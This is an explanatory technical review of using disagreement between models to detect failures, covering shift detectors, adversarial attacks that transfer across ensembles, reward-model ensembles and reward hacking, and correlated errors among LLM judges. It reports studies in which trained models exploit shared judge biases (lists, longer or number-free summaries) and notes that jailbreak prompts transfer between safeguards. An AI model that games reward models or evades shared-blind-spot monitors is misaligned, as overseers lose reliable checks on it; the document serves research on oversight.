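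*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a diagram of a perfect classifier to show how a critic trained to disagree can raise a false alarm. The new inputs move to a region where the classifier is still always right but there are no training points. The critic can therefore draw its boundary differently there without losing accuracy on the training data, and this sets off the alarm. The alarm shows that the training data no longer settle the answers. A developer needs some labels for the new inputs to find out whether the deployed network gets them wrong.

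They also ran Detectron on health survey data with simulated shifts. On batches of 2,000 or more samples, it caught 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method caught fewer harmful shifts, 40% at 2,000 samples and 74% at the largest batch size, but only 2% to 4% of its alarms were false.

These numbers come from one dataset and from the developers of a competing method. Detectron also raised an alarm on 1,126 of 1,700 unshifted batches of 100 samples, while a test calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate should have raised about 85. The objection about harmless shifts can't explain these false alarms, since there was no shift, so something in the set-up may have upset the calibration.

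The competing method trains a second model to predict which inputs the first one gets wrong, and monitors for a rise in predicted errors. This method can miss problems too, because the second model has to learn from errors in labeled data. The background network makes no errors on familiar photos, so the second model would have no examples from which to learn that cows on beaches cause errors. A critic doesn't need past errors, so it is better suited to detecting reliance on a false cue that has always worked until now.

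Amoukou and colleagues also point out that tests like Detectron work on a batch of fixed size, while data in use usually arrive continuously. Repeating the test raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false alarm rate per batch, a hospital that tested one batch a day would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days if its data didn't change. A false alarm can do harm if it leads people to withdraw a model that works. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that patients at a hospital where Detectron raises an alarm could receive worse care because doctors there can't use the model.

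### Putting a limit on the error

A critic can also give an upper limit on how often the deployed network is wrong on new data. Rosenfeld and Garg proposed such a limit in 2023, based on what they call disagreement discrepancy. This is the critic's rate of disagreement with the deployed network on new data, minus its rate of disagreement on familiar data. Their limit is

error on familiar data + largest disagreement discrepancy + an allowance for sample size.

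A critic that always gave the true answer would disagree with the deployed network exactly when that network was wrong, so its discrepancy would equal the increase in the network's error. The limit therefore holds if training finds a critic with at least that much discrepancy.

In the animal example, the background network makes no errors on familiar photos. A critic that uses shape disagrees with it on none of the familiar photos and 40% of the new ones, so the limit is 40%, which is also the true error. If the deployed network uses shape, the limit is still 40%, although the true error is zero. The limit holds in both cases, but in the second it is much too high, for the same reason that Detectron would raise a false alarm.

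The more dangerous failure is a limit that is too low, which happens if training doesn't find a strong enough critic. The critic's design can cause this. In the experiments in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, the critic was a single trainable layer on top of the deployed network, whose weights stayed fixed. If a deployed network kept only information about the background, a critic built this way couldn't use the animal's shape.

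The same study found another cause in the loss function. A disagreement rate counts each answer as either the same or different, so developers can't use it to find which small adjustments to a network would help, and they train critics on a smoother substitute instead. The study proves that the substitutes used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Detectron are inconsistent when there are more than two classes, meaning that a critic can minimize them perfectly and still not have the largest possible discrepancy.

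For example, suppose there are five classes, and one kind of input makes up 2% of the familiar data and 4% of the new data. A critic that disagrees on these inputs gains 4 percentage points of disagreement on the new data and loses 2 points of agreement on the familiar data, so it should disagree. But if both datasets have equal weight, Detectron's loss is lowest when the critic gives a third of its probability to the deployed network's answer and a sixth to each of the other four. The deployed network's answer is still the most probable, so the critic agrees.

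The study replaces the disagreement loss with

−log(1 − the critic's probability for the deployed network's answer).

In the example, this still leaves a third of the probability on that answer, but the other two thirds can now all go to one class, which then becomes the critic's prediction. The study presents a proof that the new loss is consistent for any number of classes. But the example suggests that this result needs a further condition, because spreading the two thirds evenly gives an equally low loss, and the critic would then still agree.

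In practice, the new loss found stronger critics. It matched or beat Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. When the researchers altered half of the new images to make the limit fail, the new loss found the largest discrepancy every time. They also used it in Detectron and tested the result on the heart data, this time with five levels of disease. The score below is the chance that a shifted batch produces a stronger signal than a familiar one.

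| Heart patients in the batch | Original loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The choice of loss mattered most when there were few samples. The two losses are identical when there are only two classes, so the earlier results on tissue slides and heart patients don't change. With either loss, when the researchers asked for an error limit that would rarely fail, it still failed more often than it should have.

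### Monitoring patients without keeping their records

Each time Detectron tests a new batch, it needs the original training data and has to train new critics. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for that long, or may not have the computing power. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that needs neither the records nor further training.

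D3M does its training in advance. The last layer of the network produces a range of possible scores for each class instead of a single score. Training maximizes

average log-probability of the correct label − distance between the range of scores and a standard bell curve,

where the second term keeps the network from becoming too sure of its scores. The developer then takes a batch of familiar cases and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from these ranges. D3M records how often the most contrary set disagrees with the network's main answers. It does this for 1,000 familiar batches to learn what is normal. In use, it calculates the same number for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result is in the top 10% of the familiar range.

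On the tissue slides, D3M detected 89%, 93% and 99% of shifted batches of 10, 20 and 50. On the heart patients, it detected 38%, 25% and 69%, and the results varied widely between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as competitive with Detectron, but the comparison gives D3M an advantage. D3M had a false alarm level of 10%, while the figures for the other methods are those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a level of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected these same shifts, which a hospital can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. With batches of 200, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets.

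The most realistic test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days from data such as laboratory results, vital signs and diagnoses. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on older records and then tested it on successive half-year periods up to 2021. Its accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while some rival detectors raised many more. This is useful evidence about how D3M responds to changes in the data that don't harm accuracy, which the Detectron experiments did not provide for Detectron.

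In the test of a harmful change, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then given data with growing numbers of patients over 85. Its accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change, but so did all the other methods. The change was also extreme, since 0.8% of the younger group died within the period compared with 7.8% of the older group, and a hospital could have noticed it from the patients' ages alone.

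D3M gains its speed by enforcing much less disagreement. Its alternative answers all come from one network and differ only in the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues found that these alternatives mostly agreed with the main answer, so they added more randomness to make the alternatives vary. If the earlier layers had learned to use only the background, every alternative would depend on the background too. The network would confidently classify a cow on a beach as a camel, and D3M would probably not flag the error. Pagliardini and colleagues similarly criticize another method whose networks share their early layers, because any cue those layers discard is lost to all the networks.

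### How flexible the critic should be

Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealized version of D3M rarely raises false alarms, but they count a shift as harmful if some model that does equally well on the training data disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data. By that definition, the 400 photos with swapped backgrounds are a harmful shift even for a network that gets them all right, so the proof is consistent with the objection about harmless shifts. The definition matches a real loss of accuracy only under further conditions, including a limit on how far the data have moved.

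Their analysis also shows why flexibility matters so much. The extra disagreement available on new data equals the distance between the old and new data, minus a term for how far the permitted models fall short of the ideal critic. A very flexible model can agree on the old data and disagree on the new data almost at will, so this term is close to zero and nearly any change counts as harmful. A simple model has less freedom. If it must separate the training points with a straight line, few other lines may fit them equally well, and those lines can't differ much elsewhere.

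Ginsberg and colleagues warn that Detectron may miss a harmful shift if the type of model isn't flexible enough for the task, because the critics have the same limits. A developer therefore has to choose a critic that is flexible enough to learn a real second cue but not so flexible that it can fit an arbitrary one. The disease detector handles this by stopping training early, and Detectron by comparing the result with results from familiar batches. Neither method can determine from unlabeled data whether the second cue is better than the first.

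### Errors that every network learns

All these methods require the networks to agree with the training labels, so they can't expose an error in those labels. If the people who labeled the photos had called every young camel a cow, the background network and the shape network would both learn to do the same. Training them to disagree on new photos wouldn't help, because a network that called a young camel a camel would have to contradict the labels on similar training photos, and the training loss penalizes that.

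The methods also can't detect a change in the right answer for the same input. For this reason, Ginsberg and colleagues restrict their test to changes in the inputs. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate among patients with a certain set of test results. Their records would look the same as before, so a critic could disagree with the mortality model no more often than it could on the old data. The model would overestimate these patients' risk, and only their outcomes would reveal the error.

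## What happens when something searches for the shared error

In the experiments so far, shared errors turned up by chance. If two models are both wrong on one input in a thousand, a hospital will meet such an input about once in every thousand cases. An attacker who can try many inputs may find one deliberately and use it repeatedly. Training can have the same effect without an attacker. If a developer rewards a model for answers that a panel of judges scores highly, the answers that all the judges overrate will be among the most rewarded. In both cases, the rate of shared errors on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how often they will occur.

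### Why an attack on one network often works on another

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. In an image, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. These inputs often fool networks other than the one they were made for, which researchers call transfer. If an altered image also fools the model used to check the first one, comparing their outputs may not reveal the error.

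The reason is easiest to see in a model that adds up small contributions from many pixels. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and a tiny change to each one moves the model's score by 0.001 in the wrong direction. Together the changes move it by 10, which may be enough to change the answer. If a second model responds in the same direction to 75% of the changes and the opposite direction to the rest, its score moves by 5. If it responds in the same direction to only half of them, the effects cancel out. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that for linear models, which add up contributions in this way, transfer depends directly on how similar the models are.

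*RobustBlack* (2024) lists several proposed explanations for why attacks transfer between larger networks. Networks trained on the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. They may also learn the same faint patterns, which help predict the label but mean nothing to a person. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) traces transfer to the way networks store features in overlapping form, so that changing several features at once can push the network toward a wrong answer. The study compared models with different random starting points. When all the features in the training data were correlated, the models arranged them alike and 98% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when features were correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated.

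How independent two models are can also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested programs that recognize faked media. One kind of attack transferred mainly between detectors built on the same underlying network, while another transferred mainly between detectors with the same pretraining and training data, even if their architectures differed. A developer who tested a pair of detectors against only one of these attacks could therefore be wrong about whether the other would transfer between them.

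### Ensembles trained to resist attack

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three networks together to reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between them. Rewarding networks for making different errors on the training images can lower accuracy, so they instead rewarded the networks for spreading the probability not given to the right answer over different wrong answers.

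Suppose all three networks give a photo a 70% probability of being a dog. One divides the other 30% among car, frog and ship, another among plane, truck and cat, and the third among bird, deer and horse. All three still answer "dog", but a change to the photo that pushes one toward "frog" should have less effect on the others. The diversity score is 1 when the wrong answers don't overlap, as here, and 0 when two networks divide their leftover probability in the same way. A separate term rewards less certain predictions from the group. Without it, training would push the probability of the right answer toward 100% and leave little to divide among the wrong ones.

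On CIFAR-10, this raised the individual networks' error rate from about 8.5% to 9.5% but lowered the ensemble's from 6.78% to 6.56%. Under one standard attack, the ensemble classified 48.4% of images correctly, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. Attacks made against one member also fooled the others less often.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen published defenses, including three ensembles whose members differed by design. They fitted attacks to each defense and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen.

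| How the networks differed | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the fitted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spread their leftover probability over different wrong answers | 48.4% | 0% |
| Each learned a different grouping of the classes | 57% | under 5% |
| Used different numerical precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |

In the last row, the original test allowed larger changes to the images than the fitted attack did, so the real drop is greater than it looks. Much of the fall in the first row came from running a standard search for longer, because the original tests had stopped it before it finished. The training had therefore made the ensemble's errors slower to find but had not removed them.

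These figures measure the ensembles' combined answers, so they reflect how well the ensembles corrected errors more than how well they flagged them. The ensemble with different precision decided by majority vote, so an attacker needed to fool only two of its three members, and the third might still have disagreed. Tramèr and colleagues left readers to work out whether the ensemble with different groupings would be harder to beat if it rejected every input on which its members' outputs didn't all fit the same class.

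Pang and colleagues tested whether their ensemble's diversity score could help detect altered images. Even with attacks that fooled the ensemble almost every time, the score could help separate 1,000 altered images from 1,000 normal ones. But these were standard attacks, designed only to cause a wrong answer. An attacker who knew the score was being checked would look for an image that produced both a wrong answer and a normal score. Tramèr and colleagues found that many methods for detecting altered inputs fail against attacks designed to evade them.

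### What later work says about diversity as a defense

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists five methods for this kind of training published between 2019 and 2022, including the one by Pang and colleagues. More recent studies have found that making each network more robust can make the networks' remaining weaknesses more alike.

The usual way to harden a network is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared networks by the parts of an image where they remained sensitive to attack. The similarity was close to zero between two ordinary networks, and between an ordinary network and a hardened one. It was consistently positive between hardened networks, even when their architectures differed. A simple attack on one hardened network transferred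 to others about as well as the best method designed for transfer.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) offers an explanation. Hardened networks stop relying on narrow cues, such as local textures, and learn to use the visible parts of the object. This improves each network, but they all rely on the same parts, so an attack on those parts works on all of them. The study also found that attacks developed on hardened networks worked on many kinds of network, whereas *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found little transfer outside the hardened group, so it is unclear whether pairing a hardened network with an ordinary one would expose more attacks.

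*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found the same conflict with another way of hardening networks, which limits how quickly their outputs can change with the input. Each network became more robust, but attacks transferred more easily between them, which reduced the benefit to the ensemble as a whole. Adding a training method that made the members more diverse reduced transfer and made the ensemble more robust to random noise and to attackers who couldn't see inside it.

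The kind of attacker seems to explain much of the difference between these results and the earlier failures. Tramèr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything about the ensemble and could search for inputs that defeated all its members at once. Diversity helps more against an attacker who has to practice on a substitute model and hope that the attack transfers. A developer who uses a second model as a check therefore has a reason to keep it private. Attacks may still transfer to a private model, even one with a very different design. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that hand-designed features gave no protection against attacks transferred from neural networks, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that prompts made to defeat one language-model safeguard worked about as well against others.

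### Reward models and reward hacking

Developers of language models face a similar problem during training. Many use a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to predict how much people would like it. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

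so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer can then generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Either way, the process favors responses that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting such errors rather than by giving a better answer. At first, true quality usually rises with the score. If the search continues, quality often starts to fall while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. A useful alarm would go off before quality starts to fall.

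An early test of whether disagreement could reveal a reward model's errors was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. To measure the errors exactly, they treated the answers of a reward model trained on all the human judgments as correct. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. The ensemble also did no better when they used disagreement to choose its 4,096 training comparisons than when they chose them at random. Krogh and Vedelsby had found a clear benefit from choosing by disagreement in their toy problem, but their networks had not all started from the same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving suspected that sharing a pretrained model had left their reward models too similar. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods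 for estimating reward models' uncertainty, likewise found that the models' size and initialization mattered most.

### Penalizing disagreement

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used disagreement to change the score. They trained five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The invented example below shows how these rules can differ.

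| Response | True quality | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 16 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Between A and B, the average picks B because of one reward model's mistake, while the other two rules pick A. But all three rules rank C, the worst response, highest because all five reward models overrate it by the same amount.

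Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment. For each prompt, they generated up to 12,500 responses and kept the one with the highest combined score. When they combined scores by taking the lowest or by penalizing variance, they saw no overoptimization, even when a quarter of the reward models' training labels were deliberately wrong. With those wrong labels, taking the plain average did lead to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate it, which made the final model noticeably worse.

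They also tracked the variance among the reward models during reinforcement learning. When they trained the language model on the average score, the variance rose almost threefold, or about 2.5-fold with the wrong labels. With the variance penalty and the wrong labels, it rose by only about 20%. The penalty prevented a lot of reward hacking, but it also made disagreement less useful as a warning. Once a language model gets a higher reward for responses on which the reward models agree, low disagreement may mean either that the responses are good or that training has led the model to produce responses like C.

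### Errors that every reward model shares

The five reward models in that study came from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether introducing differences earlier, during pretraining, would help more. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also determined which part of the same text collection each model saw. They then turned each model into a reward model five times.

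The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed about responses selected for high scores. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they made different choices more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining as the selecting model also overrated its choices, while those with different pretraining scored them significantly lower. A developer would therefore have learned more from a checker with different pretraining.

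This difference also made ensembles better. On a summarization task, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with ones written before any selection. It preferred the selected summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had selected it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining had, and 90% when an ensemble with different pretraining had. Ensembles with different pretraining also showed the least overoptimization in reinforcement learning.

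However, Eisenstein and colleagues found five kinds of reward hacking that persisted in every ensemble. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Lists had made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons, so people had shown no preference for them. Training for summary quality made summaries twice as long, with far more text copied from the original. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, probably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances for error. The training had moved the responses far from anything in the human comparisons, and the reward models all generalized in the same wrong way.

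Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated responses with a larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, and with a general language model that had not seen that data. The general language model revealed more cases in which further training made the responses worse.

Choosing evaluators from different makers doesn't guarantee that this will work. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on the average judgment of four evaluators: the model itself and one each from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The model's accuracy on grade-school math problems improved at first, then declined with longer training while the evaluators' average score kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that if an ensemble's members share a bias, adding members leads training toward the behavior that scores highest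 on their biased average.

### How the error grows with the search

Afrin and Shihab worked out how much damage a search of a given size can do. Suppose a developer generates K responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel of judges. The overstatement is that response's average score minus its true quality. If large errors are no more common than a bell curve allows, the expected overstatement is at most

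b + √(2 × v × log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. The term b is the panel's average leniency on that prompt, which is the same for every response and so doesn't affect which one wins. The term v measures how much the panel's average error varies from one response to another. If the errors follow a bell curve, v is the variance of that average, which for equally variable judges equals one judge's variance divided by the effective number of votes.

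The square root comes from how rare large errors are. On a bell curve, the chance of an error above t standard deviations shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−t²/2). Finding one therefore takes about e^(t²/2) tries, so the largest error in K tries is about √(2 log K) standard deviations. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent. The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors, and for any positive number s, the expected value of that largest error is at most (log K)/s + sv/2. Minimizing this bound over s gives the square-root term. A similar argument shows that the winner's true quality is, on average, at most twice that term below the quality of the best response in the group.

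The table applies the formula with b at zero, using one judge's standard deviation as the unit.

| Panel | K = 2 | K = 32 | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.18 | 2.63 | 3.72 | 5.26 |
| Ten judges, error correlation 0.3 | 0.72 | 1.60 | 2.26 | 3.20 |
| Ten judges, error correlation 0.9 | 1.12 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 5.01 |

The limit grows slowly, rising only about 40% when the number of responses goes from a thousand to a million. But ten highly correlated judges are hardly better than one. Even at a correlation of 0.3, searching through a million responses can produce a larger error with ten judges than searching through 32 can with one.

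Disagreement doesn't have to grow with the search. If the errors follow bell curves, are unrelated to quality and are equally correlated between every two judges, the judges' average error is statistically independent of their spread. Picking the response with the highest average then favors neither large nor small disagreements. In the second row, going from two tries to a million raises the limit on overstatement from 0.72 to 3.20, but the expected spread stays at 0.63 of one judge's variance, so an alarm based on that spread would be no more likely to go off.

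### Audits of real judges

Afrin and Shihab also ran searches with real reward models. In one audit, two judges scored a small language model's responses to 120 prompts, and a stronger reward model stood in for true quality. The largest average error among the responses rose from 0.17 with two responses per prompt to 1.02 with 32, which confirms that errors grow with the search. Both figures were well below the formula's limits of 0.98 and 2.20. Disagreement was 0.176, compared with a predicted 0.147, but they report only this one figure for it, so the audit doesn't show whether disagreement grew too.

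In a larger audit, four judges from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent votes. With 32 responses per prompt, using these panels instead of a single judge reduced the overstatement of quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The quality of the selected responses improved less. Their gap to the best available response shrank from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first model and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

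The most informative audit used grade-school math problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. Five judges scored 32 responses to each of 120 test problems. At least one response was correct on about 37% of the problems, but the response with the highest average score was correct on only 10%. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average raised this to 10.8%, a change within the margin of error. Coste and colleagues found a much larger benefit from such a penalty, but they searched up to 12,500 responses. The model in the math audit also solved only 3% of problems per attempt, which left few correct responses to find.

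Afrin and Shihab tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task by comparing the judges' scores with the right answers on 80 pairs of responses. The resulting limit was no better than the one that follows from the range of possible scores. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Does disagreement warn in time?

On this evidence, disagreement can reveal that a model is exploiting errors specific to some of its judges, but not an error they all share. Coste and colleagues saw the rise in variance that a developer would hope for. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models agreed less about how to rank responses as reinforcement learning went on, especially if their pretraining differed. Both results suggest that training had led to unfamiliar responses, on which the reward models' errors no longer matched. But neither experiment was designed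 to test whether an alarm based on disagreement would have gone off before true quality began to fall.

When judges share an error, the score can diverge from true quality without warning. If every judge adds two points for a list, a model that learns to write lists gains two points and the spread between judges stays the same. Afrin and Shihab's proof about scores implies that disagreement can expose this bias toward lists only if the developer finds a judge without it. The developer should also keep that judge out of the training score, because otherwise the model may learn to satisfy it too.

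Developers may get an earlier warning by studying the training process instead. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before an expensive training run begins, the step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts will be reward hacking. It bases the prediction on other, typically cheaper runs with the same prompts. Checking the model for reward hacking before training isn't enough, because a model that rarely does it at the start may find a trick later and soon use it often. The timing of reward hacking also changed markedly with the learning rate, the number of attempts per prompt and the order of the training material.

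## How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models also share errors on ordinary questions, even when no attacker or reward-driven training is searching for them. Researchers can count these errors because public leaderboards record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two such leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

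| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Random wrong answers would match less often on Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, than on Helm, where each has three. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. The oddest pair was a Google model and one from a company called Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A developer who had paired them because they came from different companies would have found almost none of these errors by looking for disagreements.

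*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separately measures how often two models are both wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer, starting from the questions that at least one model gets wrong. Suppose there are 300 of these questions, both models are wrong on 120, and they give the same wrong answer on 72. The rate of joint failure is 120/300, or 40%, and the rate of agreement within joint failures is 72/120, or 60%. The 60% alone doesn't show how often both models are wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives 24%, the share of the 300 questions on which comparing the models' answers doesn't reveal an error. The models disagree on the other 228 questions, including 48 on which they give different wrong answers.

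### Better models, more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues also found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also matched more often, even after accounting for company. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

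Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, which they call CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If one model gives two options 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. With four options and 80% accuracy, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both were wrong, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If two such models agree 80% of the time, their similarity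 is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The study covered more than 130 models, according to The Decoder's news report *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*.

Shared errors already distort how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the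 same mistake itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself.

The trend doesn't necessarily mean that comparing better models misses more errors in total. This invented example shows what can happen instead.

| | Each model wrong | Both wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Errors missed, as a share of all questions | Share of each model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker pair | 40% | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 69% |
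| Stronger pair | 10% | 6% | 80% | 4.8% | 52% |

Comparing the two stronger models exposes a smaller share of their errors, but they make so many fewer errors that fewer go undetected. People who use the stronger pair will rarely see both models agree on a wrong answer, but when one model is wrong, the other is less likely to disagree with it.

Some of the trend may also come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that in some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed. Such flaws can make better models seem to share more errors, because models that know the true answer are marked wrong together. For example, if the answer key is wrong on 2% of questions and good models all give the true answer to these, the faulty questions make up only 5% of the recorded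 errors of a model that is marked wrong on 40% of questions, but 40% of the recorded errors of a model that is marked wrong on 5%.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Comparing two models is the simplest case, but developers often use larger panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

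| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models agreed | 290 | 29 |
| At least one differed | 430 | 251 |

Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and split verdicts 63.1%, so disagreement is a warning sign. But 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the models had made independent errors.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for effective votes, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five of the judges would have been equivalent to 1.96. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Rewording the prompt or reordering the labels hardly changed the effective number of votes, but asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. This fits Althoubi's finding that a model's wrong answers match more often when reasoning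 is on.

Choosing judges from different makers didn't help much either. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven that remained were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues found lower error correlation between families than within them (0.26 against 0.36 in one comparison), but almost no reduction in false agreement.

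The table shows better results for flagging errors. Sending every split verdict to a person would have caught 251 of the majority's 280 errors (90%), but it would have meant reviewing 681 of the 1,000 items. Every model was wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of those the models split between the two wrong labels, so the rule would still have flagged them.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison favors people, because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels independently from the pool of 100, and the correct answer was the most common label in that pool. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counted as correct. The figures are therefore good evidence that the models share errors that people don't, but weak evidence about errors that people share.

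On the items that all nine models got wrong, 51% of their answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole set. The models seem to share a systematic error of labeling items as contradictions when people don't.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models can't show how often a whole group fails at once. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question, and each model gets two of them wrong. The two groups of three models below both include models A and B and differ only in the third model.

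| Kind of question | A | B | Third model, group 1 | Third model, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong |

In both groups, any two models are both wrong on exactly a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent, so the correlation between every pair's errors is zero. But the three models in group 1 are never all wrong, while those in group 2 are all wrong on a quarter of the questions. If these are yes-or-no questions, group 1 is unanimous only on the fourth kind of question, where it is always right, and group 2 is unanimous only on the first kind, where it is always wrong.

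Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured the all-wrong rate directly, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | All models wrong | Rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition math | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming (18 models) | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
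| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (52 models) | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to 3% |
| Graduate-level science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

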